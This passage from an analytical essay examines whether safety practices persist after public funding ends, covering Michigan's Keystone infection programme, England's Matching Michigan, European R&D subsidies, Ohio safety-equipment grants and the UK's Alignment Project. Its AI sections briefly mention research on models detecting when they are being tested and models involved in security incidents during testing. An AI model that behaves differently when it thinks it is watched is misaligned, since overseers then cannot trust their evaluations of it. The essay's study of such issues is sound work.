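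Marsteller and colleagues (2012) then ran a cluster-randomised trial (one that assigns whole hospitals or units to a programme at random) outside the Keystone project. Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The trial is good evidence that the programme reduces infections, but it didn't test whether the reduction lasts after a grant ends.

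Outside pressure also grew after 2005. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat these infections in October 2008, and from 2011 it tied part of hospitals' payments to reporting their infection rates. In 2009 the health secretary called on hospitals to cut central-line infections by 75% in three years, and the federal health department had $50 million available for states to fight infections acquired in health care. Most of the 36-month data probably predate these changes, but the ten-year results came after them, and in 2013 Medicare's payment rules gave Michigan hospitals a financial reason to keep their rates low.

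Keystone's leaders chose not to publish each hospital's infection rates. According to Relias Media, they feared that publicity would shift attention from "doing good" to "looking good". Britain's payments to family doctors had a similar problem, because they improved records more than care.

### Profit, monitoring and belief

Hospitals had a financial reason to continue the practices, which cost little to repeat once staff had learned them. PSNet's *The business case for quality* (2012) reports that the savings from preventing infections greatly outweighed the programme's cost. In terms of the set-up cost example, the yearly benefit seems to have far exceeded the yearly cost.

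In Relias Media's *Study shows Keystone program achieved significant savings*, Pronovost recalled that hospital chief executives were split on whether preventing infections saved or lost them money, though all of them supported it. The economic analysis later put the average hospital's saving at about $1 million. Some executives thus backed the work while believing that it cost them money, as one would expect if a norm had formed. But they may also have wanted Blue Cross's incentive payments, or been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they opposed preventing infections.

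Much of the programme's structure also continued after the grant ended. The organisers told units to keep their teams, teach the practices to new staff, and continue to collect and report monthly data. Nearly all units said informally that they were doing so, but Pronovost and colleagues had no money to check. Teaching new staff is especially important if the practices are to last, because the people who attended the original training eventually leave.

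In interviews, teams said they succeeded because they trusted the infection data, had the support of senior leaders, and saw lower rates as a goal the whole state shared, not as a competition. They also credited their belief that these infections were preventable. Experience probably strengthened that belief, since a doctor who once regarded infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care would find that harder to believe after a year with none. Of 80 units in a related study, 60% went at least a year without an infection and 26% went two years or more.

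Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the gains would have lasted if units had been unable to see their own rates, or how much the continuing meetings and Blue Cross's payments contributed. PSNet notes that the ten-year analysis credits training and ongoing support, and advises policymakers not to rely on paying for performance. Yet Blue Cross had been paying for performance in Michigan, and its support for the hospital association's safety centre continued for years. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Blue Cross contributes $5 million to MHA Keystone Center* (2021) puts the insurer's contributions since 2009 at $16 million, excluding the new $5 million.

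Keystone therefore shows that a safety practice can outlast the government grant that launched it. Michigan's hospitals never lost money, monitoring and outside pressure all at once, so we can't tell from Keystone whether the practice would survive without any of them.

### Training at a single hospital

*An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* (Shimoyama, Umegaki and colleagues, 2017) describes an improvement that seems to have been less durable. In April 2010 a teaching hospital in Osaka, Japan, introduced compulsory training for newly hired doctors, with a video, lectures, practical sessions and a test. Its eight-bed intensive care unit had four catheter infections in 2009 and none in 2011, the first full year after the programme began. Shimoyama and colleagues concluded that the reduction did not last over the following three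 years.

In each of those years, however, the unit had only one infection, and its rate per patient-day was still about 80% lower than in 2009. Shimoyama and colleagues use "not sustained" to mean that the difference from 2009 was no longer statistically significant. That is unsurprising, because each comparison involves only five infections in total. The 2011 result was only just significant, with a p-value of 0.0497, and would not have been significant if the unit had had one more infection that year.

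The hospital also continued its lectures and updated the programme in 2013, so the Osaka data aren't evidence about what happens when funding ends. They are too sparse to show whether the effect of training fades.

### England's attempt to match Michigan

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, tried to reproduce Keystone in England between April 2009 and March 2011 through a programme called Matching Michigan. By the end, the programme's 215 adult intensive care units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Keystone's 1.4.

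The English programme was better designed to test causation, because units joined in four groups at different times. Groups waiting to join improved as quickly as those already taking part. Infections acquired outside intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell at the same rate. The first group started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and each later group started at about the level the previous one had reached by the end of its training. If England had measured only the participating units before and after, as Michigan did, the programme would have looked like a success.

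This comparison may understate the effect, since the waiting units knew about the programme and may have started early. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 of the units and interviewed 98 staff. Seventeen of the 19 were taking part in the programme. Staff in one of these said it had transformed their care, staff in five said it had strengthened work already under way, and staff in the other 11 attributed little of what they did to it.

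One reason was that the English health department had been promoting almost the same practices since 2007, and many staff thought they had already solved the problem. One senior doctor said that the only real difference was wearing a hat. In one unit, somebody crossed out the programme's name on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

The programme's government origin was another obstacle. Staff had worked for years under government infection targets that many considered harsh, and some suspected that officials would use the new data to shame them. A respected intensive care doctor and a senior nurse helped to lead the programme, but it still belonged to a government agency. One consultant complained that it had been "dumped on top of us from above", and would have preferred the same practices to come from a professional society.

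The US federal government had paid for Keystone, so government money alone doesn't explain the resistance. In Michigan, a prestigious university and the hospitals' own association led the work, and staff seem to have regarded it as their own. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that professionals prefer to take direction from their own community. One English nurse said that hearing that another consultant had adopted a practice had "huge impact".

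### How peers set the standard

Dixon-Woods and colleagues summarise an earlier theory of Keystone's success in which peer comparison is central. Units met repeatedly, learned what others had achieved, and felt pressure to conform. The organisers relied mostly on persuasion but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that lagged. The theory fits the behaviour of conditional cooperators in public-goods experiments. But researchers developed it after the programme, and nobody had observed the Michigan units closely enough at the time to confirm it.

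Units in England had little of this contact. Their staff met at two training events but not again, and few joined the later online seminars. As a result, staff in most units believed their own practice was normal, whatever it was. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them.

Data changed behaviour only when people accepted what the figures implied. In the transformed unit, staff discovered that their infection rate was far higher than they had thought, and the shock prompted them to act. Staff in other units dismissed high rates as bad data, or took low ones as proof that they had nothing to improve, even when they had counted infections carelessly. In one hospital, managers sent emails demanding missing data, and a nurse said the work then went back to "tick boxing".

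Senior doctors had the most influence on whether a unit changed. In the transformed unit, the consultant leading the work had a nurse watch him insert lines and encouraged her to interrupt if he made a mistake, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Another unit had a different norm. A junior doctor there said he inserted lines with no protection except gloves because that was how his consultant did it.

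At an AI lab, the counterparts of the unit's consultants would be the most respected researchers and the executives who decide when to release a model. A government grant could pay for training and measurement, but engineers would probably learn the real standard from what those people did when a test result might delay a launch. An engineer's authority to halt a release, like a nurse's authority to halt a procedure, would have little effect if the last person to use it had suffered for doing so.

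A funder could also copy Keystone's division of labour by paying for regular meetings and independent measurement while leaving leadership to researchers the labs already respect. Measurement would be harder than in Michigan, where the typical intensive care unit had about two infections a quarter at the start, enough for staff across the state to see progress within months. Labs could count frequent failures, such as how often a new model gives dangerous instructions during testing. But they have no similar monthly count for catastrophes, and a long period without one would be weak evidence that their precautions worked.

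Michigan's teams also described a common goal, whereas competing AI labs may keep their results to themselves. Staff at each lab could then assume that their own lab's practices were normal, as staff in England did about their own organisations.

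## Grants to companies for research and for safety equipment

Companies resemble AI labs more closely than hospitals do, because they compete for customers, set their own research budgets and can cancel unprofitable projects. Many governments give companies grants for research and development (R&D), which are the nearest equivalent of paying a lab to do safety research. Some insurers also help employers buy safety equipment, which can keep protecting people whatever the staff think about safety.

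### Why grant winners would have spent more anyway

Companies that win research grants usually do more research than companies that don't, partly because agencies favour applicants with strong projects and experienced staff, who would probably have done some research without a grant. Comparing the two groups can therefore overstate the effect of the grants. Economists call this error selection bias, and a study of additionality (the research that happens only because of a grant) has to remove it.

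A survey of Spanish manufacturers shows how large the error can be. *Sunk costs, extensive R&D subsidies and permanent inducement effects* (Arqué-Castells and Mohnen, 2012) uses the survey's data on 2,621 companies between 1998 and 2009. Unusually, the survey identifies companies that applied for a subsidy and did not get one. Each case in the table is one company in one year.

| | Cases | Did research that year |
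|---|---|---|
| Won a subsidy | 1,082 | 100% |
| Applied but failed | 503 | 72% |
| Did not apply | 12,698 | 24% |

The gap between subsidy winners and companies that didn't apply is 76 percentage points, compared with only 28 between winners and rejected applicants. Even the smaller gap probably overstates the effect of the subsidies, since the agencies may have turned down the weaker projects.

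Rejection mattered much less to companies that already did research. Of the 340 rejected applicants that had done research the year before, 319 (94%) continued without the subsidy. Of the 163 that hadn't, only 44 started. Yet 94% of the subsidies went to companies that already did research. The money may have increased how much research these companies did, but few needed it to continue.

When researchers have no data on rejected applicants, they often match each funded company with an unfunded one that is similar in size, industry and other recorded traits. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how ambitious the managers are. Researchers can also compare how much each group changed over time, which cancels out permanent differences between the groups but requires data on the same companies from before and after the grant.

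Such data are often missing. Czarnitzki and Lopes-Bento, in *Value for money?*, studied research grants in Flanders, the northern region of Belgium. They relied mainly on matching because 73% of the companies appeared in only one of their three surveys. Most of the studies since 2000 that they reviewed found that grants did not simply replace private spending, though some found partial replacement. But these findings mostly concern companies that still have a grant, not those whose grant has ended. *The legacy of public subsidies for innovation* (2016) criticises evaluators for this short-term focus and notes that British guidelines suggested assuming that the benefits of support to individual companies last three years.

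### A one-off subsidy in Spain

Arqué-Castells and Mohnen studied whether a single subsidy could get a company to do research permanently. One payment should be enough if the company needs a subsidy to start research but not to continue it, as in the earlier example of set-up costs.

Arqué-Castells and Mohnen estimated the two thresholds for each company from how its decision to do research varied with its size, its sales, the subsidy it could expect and whether it had done research the year before. For a typical company that had done no research the previous year, expecting a subsidy of 30% of the cost raised the chance of doing research by 17 percentage points, and expecting 60% raised it by 55 points. Companies that did research one year were also 37% more likely to do it the next, after allowing for lasting differences between companies. The researchers attributed this to set-up costs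 that these companies no longer had to pay.

| What the company needs | Share of Spanish manufacturers |
|---|---|
| No subsidy, either to start or to continue | 5% |
| A subsidy to start but not to continue | 25% |
| A subsidy both to start and to continue | 70% |

More than half of the companies in the middle row already did research. A temporary subsidy might permanently change only the rest, about 10% of all manufacturers. The 2012 draft estimated that getting them to start research would cost €110 million and lead to €453 million of research a year. It called the assumption that none of them would later stop "optimistic", with good reason, because the 25% includes 7% that would need further subsidies in some years.

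Arqué-Castells and Mohnen's final version (2015), published under the same title, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They separated the cost of starting research from the cost of continuing it, which includes what the company could have earned by using its resources differently. The cost of continuing was substantially higher, and was the main obstacle for many more companies than the cost of starting. In their simulation, a one-off subsidy substantially raised both the share of companies doing research and average spending. The effect lasted for some time but had disappeared after seven years, as companies gradually found that research was no longer profitable.

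A subsidy's effect can outlast the money and still fade over the following years. Suppose a subsidy starts research at 100 companies, and each year a third of those still doing it have a bad year and stop. After one year 67 remain, and an evaluator who checked then would report a lasting effect. After three years 30 remain, and after seven years only 6. A company that has closed its laboratory would have to pay the set-up cost again, so it may not return when conditions improve. Unfunded companies also start research of their own in good years, which further narrows the gap between them and the funded companies.

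The seven-year figure comes from a simulation, and nobody observed a group of companies for that long after a single payment. The model also can't separate set-up costs from habit. The data look the same whether a company continues because its staff have come to see research as part of their job or because it has already paid for the laboratory. Whatever the reason, these companies didn't keep doing research indefinitely once it stopped being profitable.

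### What companies learn from a grant

A grant may also change how a company manages its research, an effect called behavioural additionality. The company might attempt riskier projects, work with universities or plan its work more carefully. Falk suggests that it may also organise its research more formally. If the new methods are better, the company has a reason to keep using them after the grant ends.

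The Flemish innovation agency, IWT, commissioned a survey to look for such changes. For *A look into the Black Box*, Steurs, Verbeek and colleagues (2006) interviewed 194 companies that had received grants between 2001 and 2004, 88 that the agency had rejected and 100 innovative companies that had never applied. About 70% of the recipients agreed that since the grant they had regularly undertaken research or innovation projects and paid more attention to them. One company that used to wait for signals from its customers before developing anything new began projects on its own initiative after the grant. Some companies with little formal research organisation learned to draw up schedules and set milestones. On average, however, recipients did not agree that the grant had improved their management or networking skills.

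Of the recipients surveyed, 96% intended to apply again, so their answers are weak evidence about companies that expected no further support. Recipients also had a reason to describe the grants as important. Steurs and colleagues could check one of the recipients' claims, about what would have happened to their projects without a grant, by asking rejected applicants what did happen to theirs.

| Fate of the project without a grant | Recipients' estimate | Rejected applicants' experience |
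|---|---|---|
| It did not take place | About 40% | About 40% |
| It went ahead on a smaller budget | Nearly half | One in four |
| It went ahead on the full budget | About 10% | One in three |

Recipients were right about how often projects would be cancelled but greatly underestimated how often companies would pay the full cost themselves. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups may have proposed different kinds of project, but it is a reason to be careful with an AI lab's own account of how much difference public support made.

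Clarysse, Wright and Mustar (2009), in *Behavioural additionality of R&D subsidies*, examined whether companies keep learning from one grant to the next. They seem to have used the same survey of 192 grant recipients and 84 innovative companies that had never won a grant. Companies changed their behaviour more when they could draw on knowledge they had from the start ("congenital learning") or learn from other organisations. These effects shrank as the number of subsidised projects increased.

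A smaller effect from each new grant could be a sign that the earlier lessons lasted. A company that learned to set milestones during its first project, and still sets them, has less to learn from its fifth. A smaller effect could also mean that experienced applicants treat grants as ordinary income and change nothing to get them. To find out which, researchers would have to observe how companies run projects that no grant pays for.

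By contrast, Czarnitzki and Lopes-Bento, who studied grants from the same agency, found that repeated grants raised a company's research spending and staffing by as much as earlier ones had. The two studies suggest that later grants buy about as much research as the first, but that companies learn less from them. If so, a government that mainly wants to change how companies work would do better to give first grants to many companies than to keep funding the same few.

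### Safety equipment in Ohio

Workers' compensation insurance covers medical bills and lost wages when people are injured at work. In Ohio a state agency insures about two-thirds of workers, so the agency saves money when employers prevent injuries. Since 1999 it has given employers grants to help them buy safety equipment. Until 2009 it paid between $2 and $4 for every dollar the employer spent, up to $40,000 per grant.

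*The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) covers all 468 employers that received these grants from 2003 to 2009. About three-quarters bought equipment to reduce physical strain, such as devices for lifting materials or patients. Others bought scaffolding, slip-resistant flooring or machine guards. Employers identified the workers whom the equipment would affect, typically 18, and reported their insurance claims for the two years before installation and the two years after.

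| Workers the equipment affected | Change after installation |
|---|---|
| All injury claims per hour worked | −66% |
| Claims that involved lost working time | −78% |
| Cost of claims per full-time worker | −81% |

Claims at these employers were already falling by about 11% a year, and the 66% reduction is in addition to that decline. The 66% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 81%.

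The study had no control group of employers without grants. Instead, it used differences in when employers installed equipment to separate the effect of installation from the general decline. Employers may still have applied after a run of bad luck, because for most of the period they could apply only if they had recently had at least one injury that the equipment might have prevented. A workplace that normally has one injury a year and happens to have three will probably have fewer the next year, with or without new equipment.

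Luck probably doesn't explain most of the result. Claims rose by only about 3% in the last year before installation, so there was no sudden spike. They also kept falling for two years afterwards, whereas a drop caused by the end of a run of bad luck would have happened at once. Wurzelbacher and colleagues accept that luck may have contributed. They also report that, according to agency staff, employers who apply for such grants tend to care more than average about safety.

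Claims from workers at the same companies who were not affected by the equipment were 6% higher after installation, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. If the grants had created a general norm of safety, these workers' claims should have fallen too. The comparison also makes it less likely that employers exaggerated the benefit by attributing injuries to the wrong group.

The grants may have changed attitudes more narrowly. Wurzelbacher and colleagues note that many different types of equipment seemed to work very well, and suggest that employers may have paid more attention to the affected workers' safety in general. A consultant from the agency had inspected each workplace, and employers had to report claims every quarter. The timing fits this explanation. Claims were 38% lower in the first three months after installation than in the first year of the study, and 74% lower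 in the last three months. Equipment should start working immediately, although staff may need practice to use it well. Because the quarterly reports continued throughout the follow-up, the study can't show whether any extra attention would have lasted without them.

### Why equipment needs no norm

A lifting table takes the weight of a box for any worker who uses it, including a new one who has never thought about back injuries. The employer has already paid for it and would save almost nothing by removing it. Hand-washing in Michigan's intensive care units, by contrast, required a nurse or doctor to choose to do it every time.

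Most equipment still depends to some extent on how people use it. A patient lift prevents no injuries if nurses don't use it, and a machine guard can't help once someone has taken it off. Safety norms would matter more for these than for a slip-resistant floor, which works without anyone having to think about it.

A norm is tested when the equipment wears out and the employer has to decide whether to pay for a replacement itself. Two years is probably too short to observe this, as it was with Oslo's winter tyres. The grants are also still available. *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agency quadrupled the programme's annual budget in 2014 and then gave $75 million to more than 2,500 employers over the following years. Missouri and Texas set up similar programmes. Ohio's experience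 is therefore good evidence that one payment can buy several years of protection, but it doesn't show what employers would do if public money disappeared.

### Labs that already spend far more than the grant

In Spain, grants had the largest effects on companies that had done no research before. A leading AI lab already has researchers and computers, so a grant can't bring it into research. Spanish companies that already did research are a better guide to how it would behave, and 94% of them continued their research after being refused a grant. The Spanish result could still apply to a kind of safety work that a lab has never done. For example, a lab may employ thousands of people but have nobody who knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Hiring the first few specialists is a set-up cost even for a rich company, though the lab could usually afford it.

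A small grant can also change what a large company works on. Grants made up less than 10% of research spending at two-thirds of the large companies in the Flemish survey. Yet about 40% of projects would not have happened without a grant, whatever the company's size. The projects least likely to go ahead without a grant were far from the market or outside the company's existing business. Research on preventing AI catastrophes seems to belong in this group because it brings in few customers.

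These projects are also the least likely to last. Companies told Steurs and colleagues that they would cancel their riskier basic research first if they lost support, especially in a recession. So when a grant ends, a lab may first drop the safety research for which the grant made the most difference. The research it continues is more likely to be work it would have paid for anyway. Projects that turn out to be more useful than the lab expected are exceptions. Some Flemish companies paid for follow-up projects themselves when these no longer qualified for a grant.

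*The bang for the buck* (2025), an analysis of firm-level data, finds that companies that respond relatively strongly to research incentives also tend to be relatively large. This is a better argument for incentives that grow with a company's spending, such as a tax credit, than for a fixed grant that is tiny compared with a lab's budget. The finding concerns incentives that are still in place, and a company that responds strongly to a subsidy may respond just as strongly to losing it.

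Evidence on the long-term effects of grants often comes from companies very unlike the leading AI labs. For example, *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Subsidies on High-Tech Start-Ups* (Borgomeo, Koenig and Miotto, 2025) studies young Italian companies. A grant may have a lasting effect on a start-up by helping it survive long enough to find investors and do more research. A safety grant can't have a lasting effect on a leading lab in this way, because the lab doesn't need the grant to survive.

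Ohio's results apply better to AI labs, because a tool works the same way in a rich company as in a poor one. An AI lab could install a system that blocks copying of a trained model unless a second person approves. The system would keep protecting the model after the grant ended unless staff deliberately bypassed it. But some AI safety tools go out of date faster than a lifting table, since a filter designed to catch one model's dangerous answers may miss those of its successor. A wealthy lab might also have bought the approval system without a grant.

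In a draft paper, Arqué-Castells and Mohnen warn that a company might do research for a year just to collect the subsidy, and they suggest requiring recipients to invest similar amounts of their own money in later years. A government could put the same condition in a safety grant to a lab. The lab would then continue the work because a contract required it, at least until the contract expired. Arqué-Castells and Mohnen expect that only companies that already intend to continue would sign. This would keep out opportunists, but the government might also end up paying labs for safety work they had already planned to do.

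## Public grants for AI alignment research

The grants in Spain and Ohio were meant to change what the companies receiving them did. Most public grants for AI safety research instead go to people outside the labs, such as computer scientists, mathematicians and economists at universities. Labs can use the results and hire the researchers. Some also contribute money, as OpenAI has done for the Alignment Project, a UK government fund that UK AISI leads.

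### A fund for outside researchers

The fund was already large by the standards of independent alignment research when UK AISI opened it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

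By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000.

Much of this money comes from outside the British public sector. The coalition behind the fund includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, investors and AI companies, and some members award their own grants. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its projects would receive money from a Canadian research programme in the coalition.

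The recipients work on different problems. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should be made to forget. A British government grant will pay five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany to study full time for two years whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

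### Whether labs can receive the money

The rules don't exclude companies altogether. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says start-ups could apply, and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), also from the institute, adds that some coalition members would accept applications from for-profit companies. But UK subsidy rules may disqualify a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years.

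That limit of £315,000 is about $420,000. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, the grant would cover about 12 minutes of those costs. It might still pay for a small project that nobody at a lab had time for, but it couldn't change the lab's overall budget.

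None of the recipients named above is a leading AI lab. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the Alignment Project as support for research outside such labs. The project therefore doesn't test what a leading lab does when a government stops paying for its safety team.

Some of the Alignment Project's rules also make lasting effects less likely among the researchers it does fund. It pays all of a project's eligible costs, so a university doesn't have to contribute any money, whereas the federal programme behind Keystone required recipients to pay half. It also won't pay for staff training, or for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. These restrictions keep the funders from paying for things unrelated to the research, but training outlasted payments in the alcohol-screening trial, and equipment kept protecting workers in Ohio for at least two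 years. The project mostly buys researchers' time, which stops when the money does unless someone else pays for it.

### What the companies added

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also mentions support from Microsoft but gives no amount. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had joined at the launch and contributed computing power. The launch announcement, which Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) reproduces in part, offered up to £5 million of computing access.

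This looks like crowding in, as a government started a fund and companies added to it. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the government may have made it easier for the company to give by paying to set up the fund. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI already had a system for awarding grants and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. OpenAI's money would pay for more of those proposals without changing how they were chosen. Without that system, a donor that wanted to fund independent research would have had to find and assess the projects itself.

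But these companies were funding outside safety research before the Alignment Project existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes an earlier fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund began awarding grants in April 2024, and its most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025. Without the Alignment Project, OpenAI might have put its $7.5 million into another round of that fund.

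How much new money the British fund drew from OpenAI depends on what OpenAI had already planned to give to outside alignment research in 2026. If it had planned to give nothing, all $7.5 million would be new. If it had planned to give $5 million, only $2.5 million would be new, and if it had planned to give $10 million, the fund would have coincided with a cut. The gift looks the same from outside in all three cases, so researchers would need to see OpenAI's earlier plans, or at least several years of its donations.

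The size of OpenAI's gift is weak evidence of a change in priorities. When OpenAI joined, the trade publication DIGIT reported that the company was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and called the whole £27 million "a rounding error" beside spending on AI development. Relative to that valuation, OpenAI's $7.5 million was like a household worth $850,000 giving $7.50. A valuation isn't cash, but the company could clearly give that amount without taking anything away from its other work.

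A better comparison would be with what each lab spends on its own safety research. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share offering didn't disclose this spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But Anthropic has published figures for one sample week in July 2026, when safety received 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development (R&D) and 12% of the part used for R&D that AI systems carried out.

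Anthropic's $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs includes running its models for customers, and the share that goes to R&D isn't known. If that share was only a tenth, and the July week was typical, the computing for safety R&D would have cost about $54 million in six months. That is more than the entire Alignment Project, worth about $36 million, and it leaves out salaries. This rough estimate depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, but it shows that even doubling the company's gifts to outside researchers could matter much less than a small change in its own budget.

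### More public money in October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million for AI and related security work. The package included an extra £120 million for UK AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about cyberattacks after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing.

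The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats and help develop vaccines and treatments. According to an official description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for use of its AI models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical help. Together, the two companies would contribute up to £2 for every £1 from the government, a much higher ratio than in the Alignment Project.

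The credits probably cost the companies less than £200 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that appears to include the cost of developing new models. So if the credits are valued at customer prices, providing £100 million of credits would probably cost Anthropic less than £55 million. Unused credits cost it almost nothing. Scientists who learn to use a company's models may also become paying customers when the credits run out.

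OpenAI's promise to the AI Biosecurity Lab is nominally about 18 times its gift to the Alignment Project, but OpenAI will provide access to its most capable models through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme, so some of this support might have gone to biosecurity researchers anyway. The lab will also address a different kind of safety by helping Britain defend itself against diseases and biological attacks, including those that AI makes easier. OpenAI and Anthropic could support this work generously without testing their own models any more carefully.

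Because UK AISI has received extra money, we can't yet observe what happens after the funding ends. A lab that cooperates with the institute now may be acting on a safety norm, but it may also want to stay on good terms with a growing government body that tests its models. Similarly, an outside researcher who keeps working on alignment may be hoping for the next grant.

### Programmes that closed or changed course

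An institute's budget can grow while one of its programmes ends. In February 2026, the UK government promised that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* instead carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The published breakdown of the October package doesn't specify the amount for alignment research.

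The end of a grant matters more to outside researchers than to labs, because the researchers will have to find other money, move to a lab or work on something else. UK AISI recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, though its grant to the ELLIS Institute runs for two years. Other projects were supposed to last between six months and two years. Some of the shortest may have finished by October 2026, while the longest will continue into 2028.

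It will be difficult to identify a real end to the funding, because a researcher can lose one source of public money at UK AISI and find another there within months. The institute's first programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, supported research on protecting hospitals, energy grids and other parts of society from AI failures. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre, described initial grants of £200,000 for 12 months, with larger ones planned later. UK AISI selected 20 projects and closed the programme to new applicants. Then, in 2025, it encouraged unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project instead.

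Another programme from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Challenge Fund, began in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. In *Grants*, AISI asked applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a direct request for additionality, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim that their projects qualify. AISI could check these claims against what happened to rejected projects, as the Flemish survey did.

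Researchers could study two older programmes over a longer period. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme began awarding grants to university teams in 2023, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA later joined the Alignment Project, so the researchers it funds may also have had another place to apply for grants. A follow-up study of either programme would have to establish who kept working on safety, who paid them, and whether any lab used their methods.

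Even a complete account of which teams continued after their grants ended would mainly concern the researchers, not the labs. If half of the teams continued, that would be good for the field, but it could happen without any lab changing its own safety work. Every team could also disband after publishing a method that all the leading labs then adopted.

### Would labs use the research or rely on it?

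Some people in the field worry that governments will fund projects that only sound like safety research. Officials may not know which research matters, and organisations that are good at winning public grants can describe their usual work as AI safety. The first awards could then become the model for later ones. The Alignment Project had better protection against this than many new programmes, because its own alignment researchers helped applicants revise their proposals and a separate panel judged the revised versions. But the field is small, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, sits on the fund's advisory board. UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications.

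Safety can also be hard to separate from better performance. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to make the results of AI training more predictable, which could help developers steer a model away from dangerous behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If it does, labs will have a commercial reason to adopt it, so its spread through the industry would be weak evidence of their attitude to safety. Faster training could even intensify the race that makes safety harder in Jensen and colleagues' model.

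Another concern is that labs will leave safety research to others. OpenAI presents its gift as part of a division of labour in which labs, which have the newest models and the most computing power, do research that outsiders can't, while independent teams explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. This is sensible if both sides do their part. But suppose a lab spends $10 million a year on theoretical alignment research, gives $2 million to an outside fund, and then closes its own theory team. Its public support for safety has risen by $2 million, but its total spending has fallen by $8 million. Businesses in Tsoy's model cut back in a similar way.

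No published figures show that OpenAI or any other contributor has done this, but outsiders can't yet rule it out. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research, and Anthropic's computing figures cover only one week.

The main argument for outside grants is that labs can use the results without having paid to produce them. Anthropic, for example, told investors in its prospectus that a model's potential to detect that it is being tested is a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to judge how safe the model is. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute are studying this problem. If they find a reliable way to detect or prevent it, Anthropic would have its own reasons to use their method.

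A published method reduces the set-up cost for every lab, so a lab that wouldn't pay to invent a test might still run it. Public money could therefore affect labs after the grant ends, even if none of them received a payment or developed a norm. The effect would last only until the method went out of date, and labs would still have to pay to adapt it.

Grants also train people. According to the draft prospectus, safety research competes with model development for money, computing power and skilled researchers. A lab that hires someone from the ELLIS team would gain two years of experience paid for by the British public. That person might also bring habits from a group whose whole job was careful testing. But the lab could assign them to making models more powerful, and independent research would lose someone it had just trained.

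People already move between AI labs and government in both directions. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reid notes that Matt Clifford was the prime minister's AI adviser before he became head of international affairs at Anthropic. Labs and public bodies clearly hire from the same small group of people, but neither case is evidence about grant recipients. Evidence on the first Alignment Project grants will take longer, because most of the researchers have had their money for less than a year.

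### The missing follow-up study

No published study appears to have followed an AI lab past the end of public safety funding. The simplest reason is that the leading labs have received so little of it. The effect of research grants to outsiders is also hard to measure, because every lab can read a published paper as soon as it appears. This leaves no comparison group of labs without the research, so a general improvement in the labs' testing could be due to the grants, better commercial incentives or a recent accident.

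Researchers could learn more by tracking the people who applied. If all 60 successful projects came from the Alignment Project's shortlist, another 41 reached the final stage and received nothing. Those teams had the same help with their proposals, so they are a much better comparison group than researchers who never applied. In 2028 or 2029, researchers could check how many people from each group still work on alignment, how many have joined a lab, and whether labs use their methods. The winners probably had stronger proposals, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that only just succeeded and teams that only just failed. Few teams would be that close to the cutoff, so this comparison could detect only a large effect.

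UK AISI requires a report when a project finishes, which is too early to answer any of these questions. It could ask both recipients and unsuccessful finalists to answer a short survey two years later.

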